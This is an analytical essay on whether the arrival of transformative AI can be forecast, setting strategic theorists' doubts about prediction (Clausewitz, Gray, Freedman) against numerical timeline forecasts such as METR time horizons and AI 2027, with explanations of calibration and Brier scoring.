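# Can the Arrival of Transformative AI Be Forecast? Strategic Theory's Doubts About Prediction and the Case for Numerical AI Timelines

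## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

AI timeline forecasting is the practice of estimating when AI far more capable than today's will arrive, either as a date or as probabilities for different dates. Strategic theory is the much older study of how force and the threat of force serve political ends, running from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz to today's strategic studies. Many strategic theorists hold that nobody can foresee war, or the technology that changes it, in enough detail to base plans on. The two traditions now conflict because governments treat the timing of advanced AI as a strategic question and have to decide how much weight to give a published date.

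Jon Lindsay, who studies security and technology at Georgia Tech, put the chances of artificial general intelligence (AGI) appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero" in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (November 2025). He complained that extrapolated curves give an "illusion of precision". A few months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his middle estimate for the Automated Coder milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

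The forecasters want to tell governments, companies and the public how much time they may have, in a form that anyone can later check. They expect their forecasts to be inaccurate and revise them often; the AI Futures Project plans an update every quarter. The sceptics mostly study or advise armed forces and foreign ministries, and they worry about what happens to a plan when the forecast behind it is wrong. In *Driving in the Dark*, Richard Danzig (2011) gives the example of American armoured vehicles designed for a war with the Soviet Union. The army then used them in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the Abrams tank needed more fuel than the local infrastructure could easily deliver and roadside bombs threatened both tanks and personnel carriers. Danzig advised building long-term strategy on the premise that forecasts reaching years or decades ahead, however credible they look, "will probably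 prove wrong".

### What a timeline forecast contains

A headline such as "AGI by 2030" usually summarizes a probability distribution over dates. For example, a forecaster might give some milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 75% by the end of 2040, with the remaining 25% for later dates or never. Newspapers will report the median, 2030. But the forecaster also sees a 50% chance that the milestone arrives after 2030 or never, so the forecast would not be refuted if 2031 passed without it.

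Yearly chances and cumulative chances are easy to confuse. If an event has the same probability *f* in every year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, gives the example of a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. People who add the yearly figures get 100%, while those who average them get 1%. At 10% a year the cumulative chance passes one half during the seventh year, so a forecaster can think a milestone unlikely in any given year and still have a median well under ten years away.

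A forecast has no clear meaning until the forecaster names the milestone. AGI, in the broad sense, is AI that matches or beats skilled people at most or all cognitive work, but writers set the bar at different heights. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that equal or outdo people at most economically valuable work in many fields. Lindsay means a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. Transformative AI is defined by its effect, as AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Automated Coder is a much narrower milestone than either. Kokotajlo and Lindsay could therefore both be right, since a company might do without human programmers in 2028 while no machine surpassed people at everything.

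A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap may reflect a real delay between building a machine and putting it to work everywhere, and part comes from the wording of the questions. The delay can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 may therefore agree with an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045.

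Milestones lie in the future, so forecasters also want a quantity they can measure today. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most influential one, the time horizon. The paper came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is defined in the same way and is shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes. Horizons then grew so fast that by May 2026 METR was marking any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks.

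A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a machine can work unattended. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a system succeeds half the time on each two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary greatly by kind of work. In January METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, and a horizon of roughly two minutes for a model tasked with making coffee in the real world. METR's error bars had historically extended a factor of two in each direction, so a horizon measured at four hours could be as short as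 two or as long as eight.

### Keeping score

In *War and Chance*, Jeffrey Friedman (2019) asks how anyone could tell whether a forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance was wrong or merely unlucky when it happened. Nobody can tell from a single case, but the question can be answered over several hundred cases, and the answer has two parts.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% should occur. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Such a forecaster lacks resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

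The Brier score combines both in one number. It is the average, over all the forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A person who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

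| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who always says 90% must be right more than 70% of the time to beat someone who always says 50%. The rule also rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so raising a number to be dramatic or lowering it to be safe makes the expected score worse.

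Suppose five of ten events happen. One forecaster gives all ten a 50% chance and scores 0.25. Another gives an 80% chance to five of them, four of which happen, and a 20% chance to the other five, one of which happens. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores better, at 0.16, because forecasts with more resolution separate the more likely events from the less likely ones.

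AI timelines are hard to score because there are few outcomes to check them against. AGI has not arrived, so, as Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody has a track record at predicting its date, and good calibration on short, well-specified questions does not guarantee good calibration on this one. A distribution over dates can be partly scored before AGI arrives by checking at the end of each year whether it has arrived yet. But those yearly answers are not independent. If a milestone arrives a decade late, ten of the answers will be "no", possibly for a single reason, so they provide far less evidence than ten separate tests would.

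### Known odds and deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty, as RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it, exists when experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that describes how a system works, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. The toss of a fair coin is uncertain, but not deeply so, because everyone agrees on the odds and on what counts as heads.

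AI timelines fit the description fairly well. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has 33 parameters, one of which governs whether the growth of time horizons speeds up. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that this parameter alone could shift the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Further measurement may narrow that range, but for now the date depends heavily on a modelling choice that informed people disagree about. They also disagree about values. A government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security against innovation differently, and act differently.

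Danzig describes four levels of uncertainty, taken from the business consultant Hugh Courtney: a clear single view of the future, a short list of possible outcomes, a range within which the outcome will fall, and a limitless range of possibilities. The Pentagon's payroll for the next few months belongs to the first level, while the battlefields where a new weapon will be used decades from now belong to the fourth. Danzig argues that errors at the fourth level come from the nature of the problem and not only from the failings of the people predicting.

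In 2011 Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman reports that the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, the agency's deputy director said about 60%, and teams assigned to argue the sceptical side went as low as 30 or 40%. Obama later said that such estimates "disguised uncertainty". Friedman's remedy is to separate probability from confidence. Someone might give a 50% chance to a coin landing heads and to a candidate winning an election they have not followed, but only the coin estimate has a sound basis. Friedman says one sign of low confidence is that the analyst expects new information to change the estimate. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year between one update and the next, which is a reason to treat it as a considered but low-confidence estimate, though not as a meaningless one.

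### Three separate doubts

Sceptics of forecasting make three claims that are easily confused: that useful prediction is impossible; that people can foresee broad trends but not the form, timing or effects of particular events; and that plans should not depend on prediction even where it is possible. The second claim contradicts the first, because it grants that trends can be predicted. The third doesn't depend on either, since someone could think forecasters excellent and still refuse to base a plan on their forecasts.

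Some serious thinkers flatly deny that outcomes can be predicted. James Mattis, then a US general and later defense secretary, wrote of military action in 2008 that "it is not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome". Tetlock and colleagues use the term Radical Skepticism for the view that long-range political forecasting is futile. They contrast it with Moderate Meliorism, which expects forecasters to have skill on some topics and none on many others. A single class of long-range questions on which forecasters reliably do well would refute Radical Skepticism, though it would not show that AI belongs to that class. Friedman adds a logical objection. If nobody can say anything about the results of a policy, then nobody can say that one policy has a better chance than another, and most argument about policy becomes pointless, including the sceptic's own.

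Collin Meisel and Caleb Petry, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, take a more moderate position. They argue that the outbreak of war is nearly unknowable, but that many of the forces that make it more likely, such as shifts in the balance of power, are not. Timing is especially hard to predict. Danzig cites the historian Niall Ferguson's finding that the bond market barely reacted in the weeks after Archduke Franz Ferdinand's murder in 1914, although people had discussed a great European war for decades. Someone who applied this position to AI would accept the trend of growing computing power but distrust any specific date for transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues themselves hold a similar view, rating trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and specific timeline predictions as a weak one. Friedman disputes the general position, arguing from nearly a million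 geopolitical forecasts that analysts can be usefully precise about more than it allows.

The objection to relying on prediction when making plans would hold even if forecasters had a good record. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance that some milestone comes after 2035. A ministry that prepares only for that case has a 30% chance of being unready, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. Danzig recommends improving foresight while planning for its failure, an approach he calls "schizophrenia". Sarma and colleagues, who take forecasts seriously, also want planners to use them to lay out scenarios rather than as single dates to optimise around. Planners who follow either recommendation must still judge, at least roughly, how likely each future is, because they have to divide a limited budget between likely and unlikely ones.

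## Why strategic theorists doubt prediction

When Clausewitz was a young officer, several military writers believed they could turn war into a branch of mathematics. One of them reduced an army's supplies, reinforcements, communications and line of retreat to a single idea, the base from which it operated. He then replaced the base with its length, and finally with the angle between the base and the army. In *On War*, which he left unfinished at his death in 1831, Clausewitz called the result "utterly useless". He was kinder to those who explained victory by superior numbers. He thought it helped to know how an army's size affects the outcome when all else is equal, although all else is never equal in a real war.

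He found three faults in such systems. Their inventors looked for fixed quantities in an activity where everything varies, they counted only material things, and they considered only one side's actions. Sceptics still make these criticisms of people who forecast a contest from whatever they can measure. Lindsay recently made a similar complaint about the false precision of AI curves.

### What defeats calculation in war

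Clausewitz held that the resistance a government will meet from an enemy is the product of the enemy's means and the strength of its will. Because the two multiply, a planner who counts the troops exactly but credits them with half their real determination will expect half the resistance that comes. A government can count soldiers and guns, at least roughly, but it can only guess at will from motives, and motives are unstable. The same demand may provoke quite different reactions from two peoples, or from one people at two different times, and a trifling quarrel between states that already hate each other can set off "a perfect explosion".

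Clausewitz wrote that moral forces, by which he meant courage, fear, hatred, ambition and the talent of commanders, "will neither be brought into numbers nor into classes". He still thought they had some regularity. Every soldier knows what a surprise or an attack from the rear does to troops, and Clausewitz was willing to treat effects that experience had confirmed so often as real quantities of their kind, though he held that nobody could enter them in an equation.

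The enemy also reacts. Clausewitz asked his readers to picture two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other, so that neither man's movements make sense without his opponent's. This problem is separate from not knowing the enemy's mind. Suppose an attacker can reach a city by two equally good roads and the defender can guard only one. If the attacker chose by a rule, the defender could learn the rule and wait on the right road. The attacker therefore does best to choose at random. Nobody can then do better than a 50% forecast for each road, which has no resolution, and more information about the attacker's past campaigns would not improve it.

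Real opponents are seldom so free. They have habits, one road is usually better than the other, and an army of a certain size can't use a mountain track. Clausewitz therefore expected each side to infer the other's intentions "by the law of probability" from its character, its situation and the measures it had already taken. But he denied that these inferences could become a regular plan.

Even those conclusions rest on poor information. A commander knows his own position fully but knows his opponent's only from reports, many of them wrong. Clausewitz wrote that all action has to be planned "in a mere twilight", in which things look larger than they are. He thought people overrate an opponent's strength more often than they underrate it, so generals tend to wait when they could attack.

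Clausewitz also describes friction, the many small mishaps that separate real war from war on paper. He gives the example of a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of his journey before night, four or five leagues on a good road with fresh post-horses. At the second-to-last station he finds no horses, or bad ones. The country turns hilly, the road is poor, darkness falls, and he is glad to arrive at all. An army meets such difficulties everywhere at once. Even the least important person in a battalion can cause a delay. Fog can stop a battery from firing at the right moment, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

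Small troubles add up quickly. If a plan has twenty steps, each 95% likely to go right, and any single failure ruins the plan, it succeeds only 36% of the time (assuming the failures are independent). Technology has not solved the problem. In a 2004 study of friction, Barry Watts used the Gulf War of 1991 to show that friction persisted even when an American-led coalition had far superior equipment and won the ground war in days.

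Friction hinders detailed predictions more than general ones. Nobody can predict which horse will go lame, but a traveller who has often made the journey can allow for a late arrival, because mishaps cause delays far more often than they save time. Forecasts based on plans, such as AI companies' announced schedules for data centres or models, therefore tend to be too early. Forecasts that extrapolate from past progress are less prone to this error because the record already includes the effects of earlier mishaps.

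Clausewitz thought no other human activity was so constantly bound up with chance as war, which he called "the most like a gambling game". Weather was his standard example of pure chance. But gamblers calculate odds, and Clausewitz says repeatedly that war is a matter of probabilities, and that a general who has time to correct his mistakes can rely more boldly on conjecture. He therefore doesn't support the claim that useful prediction is impossible. He belongs with those who think people can foresee general tendencies but not the course of a particular war.

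Clausewitz argued that theory becomes more difficult as its subject moves from material results to motives acting on someone's will. It is easier, for example, to lay down rules for fighting a battle than for using the victory afterwards. Applied to AI, this would make the growth of computing power a fairly good subject for forecasting and a government's response to that growth a poor one. His hopes for theory were modest in any case, and he wrote that it should educate a future commander but "not accompany him to the field of battle".

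### The pendulum and the doubling error

The historian Alan Beyerchen (1992) supplied some of the mathematics that *On War* lacks to explain why small causes should have such large effects. In *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, he argued that Clausewitz had understood every war to be a nonlinear phenomenon, a century and a half before scientists had a common vocabulary for nonlinearity.

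In a linear system, outputs are proportional to inputs and the whole equals the sum of its parts. A grocer's bill is linear because twice as many apples cost twice as much, and apples and pears together cost the sum of their separate prices. An analyst can take a linear problem apart, solve the pieces and add up the answers. A system that breaks either condition is nonlinear. A spark may do nothing in a wet field and burn down a dry one, and two rival armies do things in each other's presence that neither would do alone. Scientists long preferred linear equations because, as the mathematician Ian Stewart remarks in a passage that Beyerchen quotes, classical mathematics "couldn't solve anything else".

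Beyerchen's main example comes from the end of the first chapter of *On War*, where Clausewitz calls war a trinity of violent passion, chance and political reason, and wants a theory that hovers among the three like an object between three points of attraction. Beyerchen took the image literally. A magnetic pendulum pulled aside and released over one magnet quickly comes to rest. Over two equal magnets, it swings to one, then the other, and still settles. Over three equal magnets, equally spaced, it follows a long, intricate path before it stops, and the chance of getting the same path twice is vanishingly small. The pendulum obeys Newton's laws throughout, with no randomness involved, but no one can release it twice from exactly the same point, and a difference too small to measure is enough to change the path.

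This reading of Clausewitz depends partly on translation. The standard English version has "magnets" where the German has only points of attraction, and Beyerchen does not claim that Clausewitz anticipated chaos theory. But the physics holds however Clausewitz is read. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell pointed out that prediction fails when tiny differences in the present can make large differences later and we know the present only approximately, as we always do.

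How badly a forecast fails depends on how its error grows. Suppose a forecaster measures the starting position with an error *e*, and the error doubles at every step. After *n* steps the error is *e* × 2^*n*. The forecast is useful until the error reaches some limit *L*, which takes log₂(*L*/*e*) steps. Measuring the starting position ten times more precisely adds log₂(10) steps, or about 3.3.

With an error of one millimetre at the start and a limit of one metre, a forecast lasts about ten steps. An instrument ten times better extends that to a little over thirteen, and one a thousand times better only doubles it to twenty. By contrast, the error of a clock that loses one second a day grows by the same amount each day. If a clockmaker cuts the daily loss to a tenth of a second, the owner can wait ten times as long before resetting it. Sceptics who doubt that more data and faster computers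 will make the distant future predictable are in effect saying that world affairs resemble the pendulum more than the clock.

The analogy with the pendulum doesn't show whether this is true. Physicists can use the pendulum's equations to calculate how fast errors in a prediction grow. Nobody has measured how quickly errors double in forecasts about a war, let alone about AI research, and a system whose errors double every decade is far more predictable than one whose errors double every week. Forecasters can also take new measurements, as the AI Futures Project does with its quarterly updates. Each update improves the forecast for the near future, though it does little for the distant future.

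More important, anyone can predict that the pendulum will stop, and roughly how soon, even though its exact path is unpredictable. If someone releases it many times from points spread evenly around the three magnets, symmetry alone implies that each magnet will capture it about a third of the time. Beyerchen grants that "anticipation of the overall kind of pattern is possible", and he notes that scientists use statistical probabilities when they can't find exact solutions. He also stresses that Clausewitz found some roughly linear relations in war, such as that small demands tend to meet little resistance, though Clausewitz attached conditions to them. Beyerchen's strong argument against predicting the course of a particular conflict is therefore only a weak argument against giving probabilities.

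### Which uncertainties a technology trend would share

Beyerchen borrows a classification of chance from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. In the first kind, a great many small causes act together, and their effects follow a regular distribution that statisticians can handle. In the second, a system magnifies one small cause, as the pendulum does, and statistics about other causes are little help. The third arises when people study parts of the world separately, but two of those parts affect each other. For example, a trade embargo will look like bad luck to someone who forecasts computing power without considering diplomacy.

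Strategic theorists attribute uncertainty to chance, the behaviour of complex systems, the limits of human minds and bodies, and the enemy. No technology or organisational reform removes any of these, so strategy stays difficult however well an army is equipped. Some of them affect technological trends more than others.

Chance affects a broad trend less than it affects a battle, which a single lost order can decide. If a hundred independent research projects each have an even chance of success, between 40 and 60 of them will succeed about 96% of the time. One absent engineer makes no visible difference to the year's progress because the effects of chance average out across projects. This averaging works only while the contributions are many and separate, so it would fail if a trend came to depend on a single factory, or on one method that every company had copied.

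The point about complex systems applies to AI with little change. Technologies build on one another, and using AI to speed up AI research creates a feedback loop of the kind that makes small errors grow. Human limits also affect technology forecasters, who misjudge, tire and follow fashion like anyone else. They have no better way than generals do to notice what they have left out.

War differs from engineering most in having an enemy. In a passage that Beyerchen quotes, Clausewitz writes that the will is directed at inanimate matter in the mechanical arts, but at something that reacts in war. Silicon doesn't react to an engineer's plans or try to mislead him, so by Clausewitz's distinction a laboratory trend avoids the difficulty he thought peculiar to war, as long as it stays in the laboratory. Some of that difficulty returns once rival states begin to care who develops transformative AI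 first.

### Gray and the missing data

Colin Gray (2014), in *Defense Planning for National Security*, reaches the harsher conclusion that defence planning is guesswork, and he does so without a theory of nonlinear systems. Gray, a strategist who had advised the British and American governments, wrote for US Army planners who had to choose what to buy and whom to train for wars decades away. He begins from what he calls a scientifically certain fact, that "we have no data from the future about the future". He argues that further study, better methods and more powerful computers will not change this. He had heard senior people in several countries speak confidently of the "foreseeable future" when they were only guessing, and he counted "What will happen?" among the foolish questions that a planner should never ask.

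Gray says that designing domestic welfare policy is difficult, but that defence planners have a harder guess to make because they must also prepare for adversaries who intend to thwart them. He had little faith in the quantitative defence analysis that graduates of RAND brought into the Pentagon under President Kennedy, and thought that modern respect for science led people to forget the limits of what it can tell them about the future.

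In Gray's view, strategists have only history left to guide them. He treats past, present and future as one "stream of time". Events do not repeat in detail, but strategists keep facing the same kinds of situation, so a planner who has studied many of them will be less surprised by the next. Gray adds that historical examples can only illustrate lessons about strategy, not prove them.

Gray's opening argument, that we have no data from the future, is weaker than it sounds. Astronomers have none either, yet they predict eclipses to the second. Without such data we can't be certain, but how good a forecast can be depends on whether the underlying processes are stable. Gray believes that some of them are. His method depends on it, since a planner who expects rivalry and war to recur is extending a past pattern into the future, as a trend forecaster does with a curve. Gray would reply that he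 doesn't try to predict dates. That is a fair reply, but it concerns how detailed predictions can be rather than whether they are possible.

He made predictions himself. The title of his 2005 book on future warfare, *Another Bloody Century*, is a forecast covering ninety-five years. So although his language often suggests that useful prediction is impossible, he defends the more moderate position that we can know the broad shape of the future but not its details. He also wants plans that do not depend entirely on a guess. Applied to AI, his method would probably lead us to expect that powerful states will compete for any technology that promises military advantage. It offers very little on when the technology will arrive, because such competition recurs in history but transformative AI would be new.

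### Freedman's history of wrong predictions

Sir Lawrence Freedman is a British historian of strategy who served on the official inquiry into the Iraq War. His book *The Future of War* (2017) traces how people, mostly in Britain and the United States, have imagined future wars since the nineteenth century, in military plans, political science and novels. He concludes, in a line quoted in E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, that "virtually without exception, they get it wrong".

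Planners throughout the book make the same mistake of expecting a decisive opening blow and giving little thought to what follows if the enemy doesn't give in. In 1870 the Germans crushed the French at Sedan, and Bismarck was then surprised by how stubbornly the French fought on. Japan's military leaders believed in 1941 that they could repeat the success of their surprise attacks of 1894 and 1904. Kori Schake, in *Book Review Roundtable*, a collection of responses to Freedman, takes the essential lesson to be that duration matters more than the first strike, because factors outside the armies' control become more important the longer a war lasts. Three American presidents made much the same error after the 2003 invasion of Iraq by announcing the end of combat too early.

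Other forecasters misidentified the opponent, as when some writers in the 1990s expected America's next great rival to come from Asia and named Japan. A team of political scientists built a statistical model to forecast civil conflict from 2010 to 2050. Its first results, published in 2009, failed to predict the war that began in Syria in 2011, and the team had to revise the model substantially. One miss does not refute a probabilistic model, and whether a list of failures proves that events are unpredictable depends on how many successful forecasts it leaves out.

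Freedman writes that the future is hard to predict because "it depends on choices that have yet to be made", including choices by our own governments. Spying can't reveal these choices, because spies can only steal plans that already exist. Mike Gallagher, then a US congressman, objected in the roundtable that researchers know a good deal about how people choose, for instance how the wish for consensus suppresses dissent within a group. That knowledge might help forecasters put rough odds on a decision, but it would hardly help them predict its date.

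Scientific training does not prevent bad predictions. In 1960 the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow declared nuclear war within a decade a mathematical certainty, as Cameron Ross, a US Space Force officer, recalls in The Strategy Bridge's *The Unknowable Future of Warfare*. Even if "certainty" meant only a 95% chance, the claim implied a risk of about 26% every year, and Snow had no record from which to derive such a figure.

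Freedman allows that it is "easier to anticipate the hardware than the politics". H. G. Wells imagined the tank before anyone built one, but he also predicted that the First World War would end all wars. This suggests that forecasts of what AI will do deserve more trust than forecasts of what societies will do with it. Freedman also warns against the opposite habits of extending the recent past and announcing a great discontinuity. Many AI timelines combine the two by extending a trend until it reaches a discontinuity.

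Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, who worked with the Pentagon's technology office in Silicon Valley, answered in the roundtable that superior technology and economic strength largely explain the results of great-power wars. They attributed the stalemates in Korea and Vietnam to American leaders' unwillingness to use all the technology they had. But this explanation depends on will, which Clausewitz said nobody could count. It is also easier to explain a result afterwards than to forecast it.

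Freedman's cases best support the view that people can foresee some trends, especially in equipment, but not the timing or politics of particular wars. He himself cautiously expects, among other things, that rivalry between great powers will continue short of major war. Since he wants readers to treat every prediction sceptically, he would also object to basing a plan on one.

### Porter and the planners' hidden forecasts

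Governments often say they share these doubts about prediction. In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Patrick Porter (2016) examined Britain's 2010 defence review, *Securing Britain in an Age of Uncertainty*. He found that its planners rightly invoked uncertainty while assuming a great deal about Western power and about their own ability to spot and prevent threats. American leaders did the same. Porter cites a 2012 defence document in which Barack Obama referred to "our inability to predict the future", and a 2014 statement in which Obama called American leadership "the one constant in an uncertain world".

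Porter criticizes planners who rely on foresight without admitting it. He starts from the premise that nobody can reliably predict the future, but his criticism would hold even if some people could. His remedy, drawn partly from Clausewitz, is to prepare for the failure of one's own assumptions. The criticism also applies to officials who dismiss AI timelines. A ministry that orders equipment to last until 2060, and makes no allowance for transformative AI before then, has acted on a forecast of its own, which nobody can check because it was never written down.

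## What security scholars say about AGI forecasts

Unlike that ministry, Lindsay has put his assumption about AGI in writing. He gives it a near-zero probability, even for 2041, and few other security scholars go that far. Many share his distrust of confident dates, but some of them expect enormous changes within a decade, while others leave the date to engineers and ask what an army could do with AGI.

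### Lindsay's reasons for distrust

Lindsay thinks that money distorts the discussion. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that total investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029, and points out that AI companies benefit from the claim that AGI is close. They may also benefit from safety rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Defence contractors and procurement offices can sell expensive weapons by warning that China or Russia could win the race. He sees a precedent in discussions of cyberwar, where warnings of catastrophic attacks drew attention away from the more common problem of espionage.

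These incentives are real, but they don't justify a probability near zero. Suppose a company would announce that AGI was near whether or not its researchers believed it. The announcement is then not evidence, and a listener who gave AGI by 2030 a 20% chance beforehand should still give it 20% afterwards. To go lower, the listener would need a reason to think companies make such announcements more often when AGI is far off. Joseph Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, doubted that AGI would come soon, but he warned against dismissing those who expect it merely because some of them stand to profit. He added that recent AI advances had consistently outpaced experts' forecasts.

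Lindsay also complains that writers on AGI contradict themselves. In a book by Henry Kissinger and three co-authors, he found claims both that AI would leave leaders unable to trust their best intelligence and that machines would kill with little uncertainty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so he regards such stories as empty. This is a fair criticism of the book, but it has little bearing on whether AGI will arrive, because people can write confused accounts of a machine's effects whether or not anyone is about to build it.

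His objection to the forecasters' models is more serious. He says that extrapolations such as *AI 2027* are full of dubious assumptions, and the disagreement over whether time horizons will grow faster and faster supports him. But if one uncertain parameter can move a milestone by two decades, a careful forecaster will spread the probability over more years, with some of it, but hardly all, falling after 2041.

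### From unpredictable to improbable

The unpredictability of AGI does make its arrival in any particular year unlikely. Suppose someone is sure that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2076 but has no reason to favour any one of those fifty years. Each year then gets a 2% chance, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2041 is 30%, because that period contains fifteen of the fifty years. If the person instead sees a 50% chance that AGI is impossible or will arrive after 2076, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2041 is still 15%.

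Detailed scenarios are improbable for a similar reason. A scenario that specifies which company leads, what its rivals steal and how the president responds will almost certainly get some detail wrong, though its more general predictions may still be right.

Ignorance of the future is not enough to justify a near-zero probability of AGI for 2041. Gray's argument that we have no data from the future applies equally to a future with AGI and one without it, so a planner who accepts it has no grounds for saying either 1% or 99%.

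Giving an event a very low probability is a strong claim, as the Brier score shows. If one person gives AGI by 2041 a 1% chance and another gives it 20%, the first has the better expected score only if the true chance is below 10.5%, the midpoint between them. Lindsay seems to mean well below 1%, since he compares the remaining chance to the possibility, under quantum mechanics, that the planet will spontaneously turn into a giant baby. That would be a much more confident forecast than Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder.

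The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called claims of imminent superintelligence "speculative and technically disputed" and urged leaders to concentrate on more gradual problems. But it also said that nobody could conclusively prove or disprove that superintelligence would exist, and compared the difficulty to that of predicting a Chinese invasion. Defence ministries don't conclude that the probability of an invasion is close to zero just because they can't predict it.

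### Machines that don't care

Lindsay's other argument for his number does not depend on the future being unknowable. He takes it from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". In Lindsay's view, today's language models still can't make moral or institutional commitments. They can be prompted to argue that superintelligence is inevitable and then that it is nonsense. People fight and die for things they care about, and he holds that the judgement behind military decisions, including their goals and values, is as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age. Since he defines AGI as surpassing people at everything, a machine without judgement could never qualify.

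The argument draws on Lindsay's earlier work with the economist Avi Goldfarb. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argued that machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper and so makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Their National Interest article, *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, illustrated the difference between prediction and judgement with the example that a machine can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying an umbrella.

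If carrying an umbrella causes its owner one unit of annoyance and getting wet causes five, the owner should take it whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20%. A machine can estimate the chance of rain, but the owner has to judge how bad each outcome is. Companies such as Amazon can do both well because they have plenty of data and have decided what they want. Armies at war often lack both data and settled goals, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expected people to matter more in war as AI spread. They had already linked this argument to Clausewitz in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), which opens with his denial that anyone can build a model for the art of war.

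But once the owner has stated the two costs, a machine can make the decision every morning without help. Judgement limits what people can delegate only where they can't say in advance what they want. This is common in war, where a government may not know how many casualties it will accept for a town until it has to choose, but less common in writing software. Machines can also produce results without caring about them, as chess programs do. A company could reach the Automated Coder milestone with systems that cared about nothing, and such systems could also transform an economy.

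Developments since November 2025 have weakened the claim that the need for judgement keeps machines from doing demanding work. By May 2026 the longest time horizons METR measured had passed two working days. A software task of that length involves many choices that nobody has spelled out, such as what to try first and when to abandon an approach. Lindsay could fairly answer that a person still chose the goal and decided what would count as success. AI abilities also remain very uneven, and under his strict definition a single lasting weakness would prove him right. That definition makes his forecast more likely to be right but less useful to anyone worried about jobs or weapons, because AI could transform both without meeting it.

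### Whether AI could command

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen doubt that machines can do the reasoning that command requires. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), they start from the difference between induction and abduction. Induction means inferring a general pattern from many cases, as when a bank learns from past loans which borrowers are likely to default. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for a puzzling fact. A general who learns that the enemy's bridging equipment has disappeared from a riverbank needs abduction to decide whether the enemy has given up the crossing, hidden the equipment or staged the whole thing, because counting past disappearances won't settle the question.

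Hunter and Bowen argue that war demands abduction while machine learning relies on induction, and that no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction. In a note, they add, following Erik Larson's book *The Myth of AI*, that general AI exists only in science fiction and that no known research programme could lead to it. Gray thought the future unknowable, whereas Hunter and Bowen claim to know that a whole approach to AI will never produce a commander.

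Hunter and Bowen's argument is weakest where it moves from how a system learns to what it can do afterwards. Working back from a software crash to its probable cause is abductive reasoning in the ordinary sense, and AI systems now do this routinely. A commander would mainly want to know whether the explanation was correct, though philosophers may dispute whether the machine's process counts as abduction. The argument is stronger about war itself, because a general often gets only one attempt and the enemy may have planted the clue, whereas a programmer can test a guess in seconds by running the program again.

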